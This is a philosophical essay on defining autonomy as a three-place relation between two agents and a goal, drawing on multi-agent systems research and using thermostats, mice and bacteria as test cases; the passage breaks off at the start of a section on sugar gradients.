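# Autonomy as pursuing goals without another agent's input, and why both parties must be agents

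## The definition and its parts

Autonomy ordinarily means self-rule. Philosophers apply the word to persons, lawyers to provinces and universities, and engineers to vehicles and software. One definition treats autonomy as a relation between two agents, in which X is autonomous from Y if X pursues its goals without Y's input. For example, a teenager can be autonomous from her parents in choosing what music to practise but not in deciding when to come home, and autonomous from the neighbours in both.

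The idea belongs to research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or people each pursue goals in a shared setting. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, claimed that autonomy is a relational concept and treated autonomy from the environment and autonomy from others separately. In later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he expressed the relation with variables, saying that X is autonomous from Y but not, for example, from Z.

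The definition has four parts. X, the first party, is the agent whose autonomy is in question. An agent is provisionally any system that has goals and acts to achieve them, which leaves open whether something as simple as a thermostat qualifies. Y, the second party, is the agent from which X is or is not autonomous. Castelfranchi also lets Y stand for the environment, and uses the term "social autonomy" when Y is another agent. The definition here covers only social autonomy, so a hiker receives input when a ranger tells her to take the other path, but not when a flooded river forces her to turn back.

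X's goals are whatever X is in fact trying to bring about. Input is whatever Y contributes to X's decisions about what to pursue or how to pursue it. It differs from dependence, which is needing something to reach a goal, whether or not its source affects X's decisions. For example, a violinist needs the instrument her luthier built to play a concert, but the luthier has no say in what she plays.

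Moral philosophers usually mean something different by autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) describes being autonomous as governing oneself, moved by considerations and desires that are in some sense one's own. On this account, autonomy is a property of one person. The entry describes two components, the independence of one's choices from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself, and treats the capacity as the core. The relational definition includes a version of the independence but does not require the capacity.

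A person can therefore be autonomous from other agents without governing himself, or the reverse. Nobody tells an addicted smoker to light up, so he may well be autonomous from everyone he knows with respect to smoking, yet he does not govern himself there. A woman who enters a convent after long reflection and lives under an abbess's command is not autonomous from the abbess, but she still governs herself on those philosophical views on which self-government depends only on how she came to her choice.

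### How Barber and Martin build their definition

Barber and Martin, two engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, give a definition similar to the short one but fuller in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*. They develop it in stages, each correcting a fault in the one before.

Barber and Martin begin by noting that researchers often call an agent autonomous if it is free from human intervention, oversight or control. This definition works when one program serves one user. But when many agents form coalitions to solve problems, the human may be far removed from what any particular agent does, and a program that took every instruction from another program would count as autonomous. Barber and Martin therefore widen the definition to require freedom from intervention by any other agent, human or not.

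The wider version does not require the agent to do anything, so a boulder on an empty hillside would qualify because it is free from intervention, oversight and control. Barber and Martin therefore amend the definition so that an agent is autonomous when it actively uses its abilities to pursue its goals and no other agent intervenes in, oversees or controls what it does. The agent has to consider its goals, decide how to achieve them and act on the decision, which a boulder cannot do.

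The definition is now too strict, because no agent is completely free from all types of intervention with respect to any goal. Others rearrange its surroundings, tell it things and give it tasks. Barber and Martin therefore restrict the definition to intervention in the decision process, the process that determines which subgoals or tasks the agent takes on to carry out its higher-level goal. They also drop the words "oversight" and "control", reasoning that any oversight with practical effect would have to work through such an intervention.

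So far, the definition is all-or-nothing and applies to the whole agent. An agent assigned a single subtask would be no more autonomous than one that had always followed orders. Barber and Martin's final step is to make autonomy a matter of degree, assessed separately for each goal. An agent's autonomy with respect to a goal is the degree to which the decision-making about how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent. Their example is a thermostat, which some people would call autonomous and others would not. They say it autonomously keeps the room within a temperature range but does not autonomously determine its own set point. People would then disagree only about how much each goal should weigh in an overall judgement.

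Barber and Martin measure freedom from all other agents taken together, whereas the short definition singles out one of them. This makes the short definition better suited to questions about who is directing whom. A clerk whose manager makes all her decisions and a clerk whose blackmailer makes all her decisions have the same low degree of autonomy on Barber and Martin's measure. Distinguishing their situations requires naming Y, the other agent.

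The other difference is that Barber and Martin count interventions in how an agent pursues a goal, while input, as defined above, also covers what the agent pursues. This often doesn't matter, because most goals serve a higher one. For example, an editor who assigns a reporter a story is also deciding how the reporter does her job. But the topmost goal serves no higher one, so Barber and Martin's measure for that goal doesn't count the act of supplying it, however firmly the supplier fixed it. The short definition counts that act as input.

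Researchers disagree about how much the origin of a goal matters to autonomy. In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno argue that most agents adopt goals from other agents, but the chain of adoption has to start somewhere, so they reserve "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals from motivations. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) considers an agent autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on that person's behalf, "even if its goals originally came from outside". The short definition falls between these views. If Y gave X a goal, that counts against X's autonomy from Y, at least in adopting the goal, but doesn't affect X's autonomy from everyone else. The short definition concerns influence on decisions, while Ferreira's test concerns authority, so an agent under no mandate that did whatever a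 friend suggested would be autonomous by Ferreira's test but not autonomous from the friend by the short definition.

### A relation with three places

X can be autonomous from Y in one pursuit and not in another, so the relation must include the goal. A(X, Y, g) means "X is autonomous from Y with respect to goal g", where X and Y are distinct agents and X pursues g. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) reports a triplet of the same form from Castelfranchi and Falcone, the autonomy of agent X from agent Y about goal B.

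Some researchers add a fourth place to the relation, for context. Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, quote a definition by Carabelea and colleagues on which X is autonomous with respect to Y for p in a context C if, in C, Y does not impose X's behaviour regarding p. Context can matter even when the goal stays the same. A pilot flying to Lisbon takes far more instruction from the Lisbon tower on the final approach than over mid-ocean. A(X, Y, g) assumes a fixed time and circumstances, which is simpler than including C in every formula.

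Everyday claims about autonomy leave out some of the terms in A(X, Y, g), so the reader has to decide how to fill them in. "X is autonomous from Y", with no goal given, can mean that A(X, Y, g) holds for every g that X pursues. Few people are autonomous in this sense from anyone they live with. "X is autonomous with respect to g" can mean that A(X, Y, g) holds for every Y, which is close to Barber and Martin's all-or-nothing formula. Work on artificial systems often fixes Y in advance. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls an agent autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn the request into a successful sequence of actions without user intervention. Here Y is always the user, so the definition does not address an agent that takes its instructions from another program.

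### Three readings of "without input"

The phrase "without Y's input" can mean that X receives no input from Y (the receipt reading), that X needs none (the need reading), or that X's decisions do not vary with any input Y might give (the variation reading). Let d(s, y) be X's decision about g when Y offers y and s describes everything else, and let y = 0 mean that Y offers nothing.

- Receipt: in fact, y = 0.
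- Need: X can achieve g when y = 0.
- Variation: d(s, y) = d(s, 0) for every y that Y might offer.

A driver trying to reach a railway station, with one passenger in the car, is enough to pull the readings apart.

| The driver | Receives none | Needs none | Decisions do not vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the way and ignores the passenger's directions | no | yes | yes |
| knows the way but follows the passenger's directions | no | yes | no |
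| knows the way; the passenger is silent, but the driver would follow any directions | yes | yes | no |
| is lost; the passenger is silent, but the driver would follow any directions | yes | no | no |
| is lost and ignores the passenger's directions | no | no | yes |

The need reading has the most published support. In the abstract of *Founding Autonomy* (2004), Castelfranchi and Falcone call an agent autonomous from others with respect to a needed resource and a goal, and "dependent" on them otherwise. *Autonomy: A Search for a Measure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines autonomy as the ability to do something by yourself.

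In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz quantify the need reading with a ratio they call fulfilment. Fulfilment is the proportion of courses of events that pass through a goal state, out of all those a robot's algorithm can produce within a time limit. A fulfilment of one means that the robot succeeds from every starting point without help, and they conclude that a thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner "does not need human input".

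The problem with the need reading is that need depends on ability, and an able agent can still do as it is told. A driver who knows the way but turns wherever her passenger says doesn't need his input, yet it would be odd to call her autonomous from him on that trip. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related argument, that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is while its capabilities stay fixed. If that is right, autonomy cannot simply be a capability. The need reading also treats every dependence as a loss of autonomy, which the definition of input was meant to prevent.

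The receipt reading has different problems. It implies that a single remark from the passenger ends the driver's autonomy even if she ignores it, although an ignored remark contributes nothing to her decision and so is not input in the sense defined. It also implies that a driver who would obey anything the passenger said is autonomous from him as long as he happens to keep quiet. That may be an acceptable description of one silent journey, but it is a poor account of the relationship between them.

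That leaves variation, which fits the definition of input best but needs a limit on what counts as something Y might offer. Almost any driver would brake if a passenger shouted that there was a child in the road. If that possibility were enough to rule out autonomy, no one would be autonomous from anyone they could hear. We can count only what Y is likely to say, or follow Barber and Martin and describe agents as more or less autonomous. Either way, the yes-or-no definition simplifies facts that come in degrees.

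Nowostawski and Purvis offer a formal test that resembles the variation reading but is much weaker. They find the word "imposed" in Carabelea's definition too vague and replace it with a statement about computation. An agent X computes its outputs from a set of data sources, and Y controls X if and only if Y can write to every one of them. Suppose that X marches wherever Y orders and looks at a thermometer only to decide whether to wear a coat. Y cannot write to the thermometer, so X counts as autonomous from Y, unless one narrows the context to the marching alone. Controlling all of an agent's inputs is therefore sufficient for directing it, but not necessary.

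### The logic of the relation

Autonomy from someone is not symmetric. Suppose a commander and a soldier share the goal of holding a bridge. The soldier goes where the commander sends him, and in this simple case the commander gets no input from the soldier. The commander is then autonomous from the soldier with respect to the bridge, but not the other way around. Autonomy can also be mutual, as with two strangers in different cities, or absent on both sides, as is usually the case when two people carry a piano downstairs.

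The relation is not transitive either, so a chain of agents who each ignore the next does not show that the first is free of the last one's direction. If Anna ignores Ben and Ben ignores Carla, but Anna does whatever Carla tells her, then A(Anna, Ben, g) and A(Ben, Carla, g) hold while A(Anna, Carla, g) fails.

Direction often passes along a chain, and the two readings then give different answers. A general orders a colonel, who orders a private, and the private never hears from the general. The private is autonomous from the general on the receipt reading, but not on the variation reading, because a different order from the general would have changed where the private went. Even on the variation reading, influence is not always transitive. Ben's decisions may vary with what Carla says about lunch, and Anna's with what Ben says about the budget, without Anna's decisions varying with anything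 Carla says.

An agent can be autonomous from each member of a group without being autonomous from the group. Suppose a treasurer pays out whatever a majority of her three directors votes for, so that her decision depends entirely on the board's. When all three directors agree, none of them could change the payment by switching sides, so her decision does not vary with any single director's vote while the other two are held fixed.

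The last person alive is trivially autonomous from everyone. With no other agents left, "for every other agent Y, A(X, Y, g)" is true of her whatever she does, even if she is a compulsive gambler or cannot form a plan. The formula is non-trivially true of an agent that receives suggestions from others around it and does not follow them.

### Social and nonsocial, relative and absolute

Sanchis sorts definitions of autonomy by three criteria. A definition is *social* if it explicitly refers to other agents and *nonsocial* if it does not. It is *partial* if it covers only some part of the agent, such as one goal, and *global* if it covers the whole agent. It is *absolute* if an agent either has autonomy or lacks it, and *relative* if autonomy has levels. He classes Barber and Martin's model as social, partial and relative. Luck and d'Inverno's is global, absolute and nonsocial, because an agent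 can generate a goal with nobody else present. By the same criteria, A(X, Y, g) is social, partial and, as it stands, absolute.

Sanchis's own model is partial, absolute and nonsocial. It counts an agent as autonomous with regard to an attribute, such as its mobility, if the agent can choose nondeterministically among several ways of using that attribute and can change its choice while running. *What is autonomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives a nonsocial definition. It defines autonomy as "not having your insides controlled by your outsides", and the outsides need not include another agent. Sanchis points out that nonsocial definitions can still apply where there are several agents. Unlike the short definition, they do not require a second agent.

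Goodrich and colleagues don't class Barber and Martin's definition as social. They quote its all-or-nothing formula as an example of researchers who disavow the social notion and stress independence from human input. The disagreement seems to be about what "social" means. Sanchis's criterion requires only that a definition mention other agents, and the formula does so, though only to exclude them from the decision. Goodrich and colleagues have in mind definitions based on the working relationship between a robot and its partners.

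"Absolute" is more troublesome, because these researchers use it in three unrelated senses. Sanchis uses it to mean all-or-nothing. Goodrich and colleagues use "absolute autonomy" as the heading for what a robot's own algorithm and hardware enable it to do, which can vary in degree. Nowostawski and Purvis call an agent *relatively* autonomous in a context if no single other agent can write to all of its data sources, and *absolutely* autonomous if no set of agents can do so together. If one manager sets a clerk's tasks, another sets her deadlines and she consults nothing else, she is relatively but not absolutely autonomous, because the two managers together supply all the information she uses.

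In that last sense, absolute autonomy is impossible in a closed system, where every piece of data depends in some way on what the agents do. It requires an open system, with data sources that no agent can affect. Nowostawski and Purvis do not regard full autonomy as something to aim for. In their experiments with evolving programs, complexity grew only with a constant flow of information from outside. They take this to suggest that a fully autonomous collection of agents would be limited in its ability to learn.

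## A thermostat: when the first party counts as an agent

A rock on a beach, like Barber and Martin's boulder, receives no instructions from anyone. If X could be any object, the rock would be autonomous from everyone.

A(X, Y, g) requires X to pursue g, so it is false of the rock for every goal g. But if "X is autonomous from Y" means that A(X, Y, g) holds for every goal X pursues, then it is vacuously true of the rock, which pursues no goals, just as it is vacuously true that all of a childless man's children are doctors. The last person alive is also vacuously autonomous from everyone else, but because there is no one else to be Y.

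Requiring X to be an agent excludes the rock, but it doesn't settle what X needs to count as an agent. The usual test case is a thermostat. Suppose one is set to 20 °C. It turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it isn't, all winter, with nobody watching.

### One goal or two

Barber and Martin treat keeping a room at a set temperature and choosing that temperature as two goals, and call the thermostat autonomous only in the first. Under the short definition, the householder who turns the dial contributes to what the thermostat pursues but not to how it pursues it. The thermostat is therefore autonomous from her in running the boiler, but not in aiming for 20 °C rather than 18 °C.

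This is sensible, but it doesn't fit their final definition very well. That definition measures autonomy only for goals that an agent actively uses its capabilities to pursue. A thermostat never tries to choose a set point, so strictly it has no degree of autonomy for that goal, rather than a low one.

Someone could also describe the thermostat as having a single goal, to keep the room at whatever temperature the dial shows. A householder who turns the dial is then telling the thermostat how to carry out that goal. Barber and Martin count this kind of intervention against autonomy, so the thermostat has little autonomy from her with respect to its only goal. Both descriptions fit everything the device does. Barber and Martin expect disputes about thermostats to come down to which goal matters more, but this one is about which goals the thermostat has, and both sides assume that it has some.

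### Having a goal and serving one

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) make goal-directedness the main requirement for autonomy. They argue that a rock fails this requirement because we naturally assume it merely moves in response to forces and does not care where it ends up. They also look for systems that can store energy and use it to respond to a stimulus too weak to produce the movement by itself, whereas a rock goes over a cliff because something pushes it hard enough. A thermostat comes close to this, because a slight chill in the air can lead it to start a boiler that heats the room.

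They take their formal definition of a goal from the computer scientist Allen Newell. A goal is a pair {s, F}, where s is the system's current state, F is a set of final states, and s is not in F. The goal ends when the system reaches any state in F. This definition fits a traveller on her way to Rome, but it implies that a thermostat in a room already at 20 °C has no goal.

Covrigaru and Lindsay notice the gap and add "homeostatic goals", which a system achieves continuously. A mother who asks her child to do the dishes sets a goal that ends when the sink is empty, while a butler who tells a new maid to always keep clean dishes in the cabinets sets one with no end. The thermostat's goal is like the maid's. Each time the room drops below 20 °C, the thermostat has a new achievable goal of warming it again.

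A goal-directed system is autonomous in their sense only if it has several independent top-level goals and selects among them. A chess computer fails because it can only play chess, and by the same standard a thermostat fails because it can only regulate one temperature. Where the goals came from doesn't matter to them. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the movies chooses autonomously even if both options existed beforehand. The short definition can use this account of goals without requiring several of them, because a system with one goal may still receive input about how to pursue it.

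Luck and d'Inverno care a great deal about where goals come from, and they set a much lower bar for agency. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) arranges everything there is in three tiers:

- An *object* has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals.

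A motivation can generate goals but, unlike a goal, does not describe a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, may generate the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno also imagine a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars, but it replaces them with the goal of recharging when its power runs low. The robot generates its own goals, in their sense, because nobody has to tell it to stop and recharge.

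The middle tier is surprisingly large. In *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1996), a table that supports someone's computer is that person's agent for supporting it. They concede that the table may not possess the goal, but say it certainly satisfies it. A rock becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs, and it can go back to being an object afterwards. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea may regard it as an agent storing a customer's drink and leave it, or as an object serving no purpose and clear it away.

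By these standards, a thermostat is an agent while it keeps somebody's room warm. It has no motivations, so it is not autonomous, and Luck and d'Inverno call this kind of agent a server-agent. A thermostat still running in an abandoned house is harder to classify. It serves nobody, which suggests that it is only an object, but Luck and d'Inverno also allow a robot's goal to be implicit in its design, which suggests that the thermostat is still an agent.

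The middle tier includes too many things for the short definition to work. If the table is an agent with the goal of holding up the computer, it is autonomous from every passer-by, because nothing they say affects how it holds the computer up. This is the same problem as with the rock. The table serves a goal but doesn't pursue it. When the room cools, the thermostat acts to bring the temperature back to 20 °C, but the table does nothing to bring back a computer that is sliding off.

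The top tier is too demanding. If X had to generate its own goals, a robot that riveted panels only on request could not be X, and nobody could use the definition to say how much the person making the requests directs it. The definition needs an intermediate test that distinguishes pursuing a goal from merely serving one, regardless of where the goal came from.

### Predicting a thermostat and rewiring it

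In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its physical constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs.

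Dennett's three stances can all be used to predict what a thermostat will do. A physicist could calculate when a metal strip inside it will bend far enough to close a circuit, and an owner who has read the manual knows that the boiler comes on below 20 °C. Dennett predicts that the thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room has reached the desired temperature. In Philosophy Now, he also describes a thermostat as "wanting" a certain temperature and regularly updating its "belief" about the current one.

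Dennett counts anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" as an intentional system, and in the fullest sense a believer. He applies the strategy very widely. For example, he says that a gardener in a place with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. He also reports an electrician's explanation that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

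If successful prediction were enough for agency, lightning would be an agent, and autonomous from everyone. The word "voluminously" partly rules this out. Treating a chess computer as wanting to keep its rook predicts moves that hardly anyone could work out from its circuits, whereas treating a thermostat as wanting 20 °C predicts only that the boiler will come on below that temperature and go off at it, which the owner already knew from the manual. On this view, agency comes in degrees and a thermostat has very little of it.

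*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the information available. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it.

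In their worked example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3.

If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned of the change over repeated trials will go left. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. The mouse counts as an agent because its policy depends on what its actions lead to.

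Now suppose an electrician replaces the living-room heater with a cooling unit and leaves the thermostat as it was, so that "on" cools the room. Let T be the room's temperature, and let e be +1 if "on" heats the room and −1 if "on" cools it. To keep the room at 20 °C, a controller should switch on exactly when

e × (20 − T) > 0,

which means below 20 °C with a heater and above 20 °C with a cooler. The thermostat's rule is just to switch on when T < 20, and e does not appear in it. When the room falls to 19 °C, the device turns on the cooler. The temperature drops to 18 °C, and the device keeps the cooler on. It will go on chilling the room for as long as the cooler can. A thermostat does not adapt to this kind of change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

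A thermostat responds to the temperature without adapting, though the two are easy to confuse. If someone opens a window, the state of the room changes and the thermostat applies its old rule to the new state. Adapting would mean changing the rule itself, which would be necessary if a replacement heater changed what "on" does.

If the thermostat's designer had known that "on" would cool the room, she would have built the device to switch on above 20 °C instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think this holds generally, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but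 the policy is frozen after training.

Under the short definition, the result depends on which of these is X. If X is the thermostat together with its designer, the designer cannot also be Y, so her choice of switching rule is X's own decision, not input from someone else. The householder is still a separate party and provides input when she turns the dial. If X is only the device on the wall, it is not an agent by the causal test, so A(X, Y, g) is false whoever Y is.

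A more sophisticated thermostat could pass the causal test by itself. If it checked whether the room got warmer after it switched on, and reversed its rule whenever the room got colder, it would adapt to the new cooling unit much as the mouse adapts to the ice. Passing therefore depends on how the particular system works, not on whether it is a thermostat or an animal.

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition may be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. They are more critical of a formal version of the stance by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which counts something as an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. The description of a device that only chooses between "on" and "off" may already be too short to compress. That version also considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in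 the pipe as an agent.

The causal test separates pursuing a goal from serving one more sharply than the other three criteria do, but it excludes the ordinary thermostat, which Covrigaru and Lindsay's account of homeostatic goals would include. Anyone who wants to say, with Barber and Martin, that a thermostat autonomously keeps a room at 20 °C has to use the looser standard.

### Whether "agent" already means "autonomous"

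Many researchers build autonomy into the meaning of "agent", and if they are right, using "agent" to define autonomy is circular. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) list autonomy first among the properties of what they call a weak notion of agency. They explain it as operating without the direct intervention of humans or others and having some kind of control over one's actions and internal state.

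If the short definition used "agent" in this sense, X would have to be free of direct intervention by others before we could ask whether it was autonomous from Y. A program that another program operated directly at every step would not count as an agent, so it could not be a non-autonomous agent. The definition would then classify almost nothing as non-autonomous.

Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, quote this list along with several other definitions, one of which describes autonomous agents as systems capable of "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world". They propose a definition that doesn't repeat the word "autonomous": an autonomous agent is a system that keeps sensing and changing the environment it belongs to, where its actions serve its own agenda and influence what it will sense later. They accept that a thermostat and a bacterium qualify. A payroll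 program does not, because its output wouldn't normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then waits for someone to run it again.

The definition is still circular, however. Franklin and Graesser use "agent" as shorthand for "autonomous agent", and they say that anything pursuing its own agenda is acting autonomously. They give the example of an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him. They count him as autonomous, though only just, because obeying George is his own agenda. But under the short definition he is not autonomous from George, because his decisions come entirely from George, although he may well be autonomous from everyone else.

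Writers still define agents as autonomous. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), for example, starts from the claim that agents are autonomous systems in the sense that things can be up to them, then characterises their autonomy by what restricts it.

One way to avoid circularity is to define goal-directedness first, call goal-directed systems agents, and only then consider whether an agent is autonomous from someone. Luck and d'Inverno, who complain that researchers use "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably, put the concepts in this order, but their explanation of agency is still somewhat circular. They say that an object is an agent if it serves a useful purpose to a different agent or to itself, and that it is autonomous in the second case. We can therefore know that a table is an agent only if we already know that its user is one. The user may in turn be serving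 another agent, and the chain stops only at an agent that generates its own goals and is therefore autonomous.

The causal test does better because it identifies goals by experiment. An experimenter changes how one part of the situation works, holds the rest fixed, and observes whether the system's policy changes. To find out whether the mouse values something for its own sake, the experimenter removes the effects that thing has on anything else and checks whether the mouse still responds to it. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The experimenter can do all this without checking whether the system is independent of another agent.

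George's follower passes this test. Suppose George tells him to open a gate, and the lever that used to open it now closes it. Once the follower knows this, he will look for another way to open the gate. So he is an agent, but he is not autonomous from George, because what he does varies with what George says. These two conclusions are consistent because, under the definition, an agent need not be autonomous.

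In the short definition, X's goals are whatever X is trying to bring about, regardless of where they came from. If a goal were X's own only when X had chosen it freely, the word "its" in "pursuing its goals" would make the definition circular again, because it would assume autonomy. Franklin and Graesser understand an agent's "own agenda" just as broadly and include goals that somebody else designed into it. Covrigaru and Lindsay, by contrast, argue that if a system has no built-in goals, anything it does in pursuit of a goal is a reaction to goals that an external agent set up, and that those goals belong to the external agent.

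### If agency depends on the observer

Defining goal-directedness first would be less useful if there were no fact about which systems are goal-directed. Covrigaru and Lindsay suspected something like this when they wrote that "autonomy is in the eye of the beholder". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for it more fully in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

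A thermostat's boundary could enclose only the device on the wall, the device and the boiler, or the device and its designer. Whether the device or the cold air is the source of the switching depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of their own method also depend on this choice. If a modeller leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the method will label a cause of that missing variable as the thing valued.

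Goals are even harder to pin down. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face the same difficulty, because a reward of zero for every outcome makes all actions equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

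An observer who counts any change in output as adaptation would say that a thermostat adapts every time it switches the boiler on, while one who counts only a change in the rule connecting temperatures to switching would say that it never adapts. Kenton and colleagues' test uses the second kind of frame, so an ordinary thermostat fails it.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Parts of it can look like a point about wording, because whether the device is an agent and whether the device plus its designer is an agent are different questions, so different answers are unsurprising. Abel and colleagues concede that choosing a boundary might seem fundamentally different from the other choices, since it determines which system is being discussed. They reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

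The argument is strongest about goals, because an observer who has already chosen the system still cannot determine its goal from its behaviour. However, experiments narrow the possible goals. For example, if someone builds a wall in front of a rock that supposedly aims to reach the bottom of a hill, the rock will not look for another way down.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but other researchers who make agency relative to an observer's choices disagree. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to time horizons and to "lenses", which fix what counts as an object and what counts as outside the system. It argues that this dependence is not an arbitrary observer effect, since the choices help specify what one is studying, and it compares systems only under the same choices. Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, even though one can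 discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy, because the strategy either succeeds or fails.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) is more critical of stances, noting that what counts as agency can vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It favors an approach called agent determinism because this tries to explain how an action begins. That approach would give the second of Barandiaran's conditions, as Abel and colleagues list them, a basis in the system itself, but it would not determine where to draw the boundary.

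If agency depends on a frame, so does autonomy from someone, because A(X, Y, g) is true only if X and Y are agents and g is a goal of X. One could add the frame F to the formula, as A(X, Y, g; F). Answers can still be wrong, because once an observer has decided to treat the device alone as X and to count only changes of rule as adaptation, anyone with a screwdriver and a cooling unit can find out whether the device is an agent. The observer also needs a reason for choosing F. Abel and colleagues leave open which reasons are good, but they suggest that one principle could come from Dennett's emphasis on usefulness, so that the best frame is the one that predicts or explains the most.

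Whether a thermostat counts as autonomous can depend on the frame, even when the facts are agreed. Suppose its dial breaks and leaves it set to 20 °C, while its sensor and switch still work. Nothing the householder does to the thermostat now affects its switching. If the frame treats the thermostat as an agent pursuing 20 °C, the fault has made it autonomous from her. But in a frame where a system must be able to change its own rule to count as an agent, the thermostat is just a broken tool, no more autonomous from her than the rock is.

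## A bacterium and its food: dependence on something that is not an agent

*E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, can take in sugar, burn some for energy and turn the rest into new cell material. Without sugar or some substitute, it stops growing and eventually dies. If "without Y's input" meant "without anything from Y", the bacterium would not be autonomous from sugar. An oak would not be autonomous from water, or a queen from bread, and no living thing would be autonomous from everything around it.

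On that reading, this counts against the definition, because needing food doesn't seem to reduce autonomy. A hungry queen can do less than a well-fed one, but her need for food doesn't put her under anyone's orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between autonomy and freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some conceptions, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. On those conceptions, hunger reduces the queen's freedom, but whether she governs herself is a separate question.

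The objection hits the need reading hardest, because with no other food the bacterium can't grow without sugar.

Some people use "autonomy" to mean self-sufficiency. Agronomists ask how far a farm depends on outside seed, fertilizer and feed, and the Dictionnaire d'agroécologie's *Autonomy in agricultural systems* links intensive farming to a loss of autonomy. But the entry lists decision-making autonomy separately from food and financial autonomy. A farmer who buys all her cattle feed may still decide for herself which cattle to keep, and the short definition concerns only this decision-making autonomy.

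### Two repairs

There are two ways to answer the objection. The *agent repair* requires Y to be an agent, which rules out sugar. The *decision repair* lets Y be anything but counts only what Y contributes to X's decisions. Sugar inside the bacterium provides energy for growth but no information about how to grow, so it doesn't count as input.

Barber and Martin's formula includes both restrictions, as does the short definition, though Barber and Martin added them for other reasons and don't discuss food. The food case can't show whether the short definition needs both, because either one alone excludes sugar. Sorting cases by what Y is and what it supplies helps separate the two restrictions.

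| | Y supplies a resource | Y affects a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Y is a thing** | sugar that a bacterium eats | a sugar gradient that steers the bacterium's swimming |
| **Y is an agent** | a rabbit that a fox eats | a commander who sends a soldier to a bridge |

Both repairs correctly imply that the sugar the bacterium eats doesn't reduce its autonomy and that the commander reduces the soldier's. They have different implications for the rabbit and the gradient.

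The rabbit is an agent, at least by the looser standards, and the fox gets food from it. Under the agent repair alone, the fox is therefore not autonomous from the rabbit it eats, just as the soldier is not autonomous from his commander. The decision repair avoids this result because the rabbit provides food but no guidance. For anyone who doubts that rabbits are agents, the luthier and the violinist can serve as the example instead. Castelfranchi and Falcone would reject this treatment of resources, since they count needing a resource from another agent as a loss of autonomy.

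The example has to be about the fox eating the rabbit rather than hunting it, because a live rabbit affects how the fox pursues it. If the rabbit darts left, the fox turns left. Barber and Martin would probably class this dodging as a change to the fox's environment and not count it as input. The definition of input used here is broader, and whether the dodging counts is less clear.

### Steering by sugar

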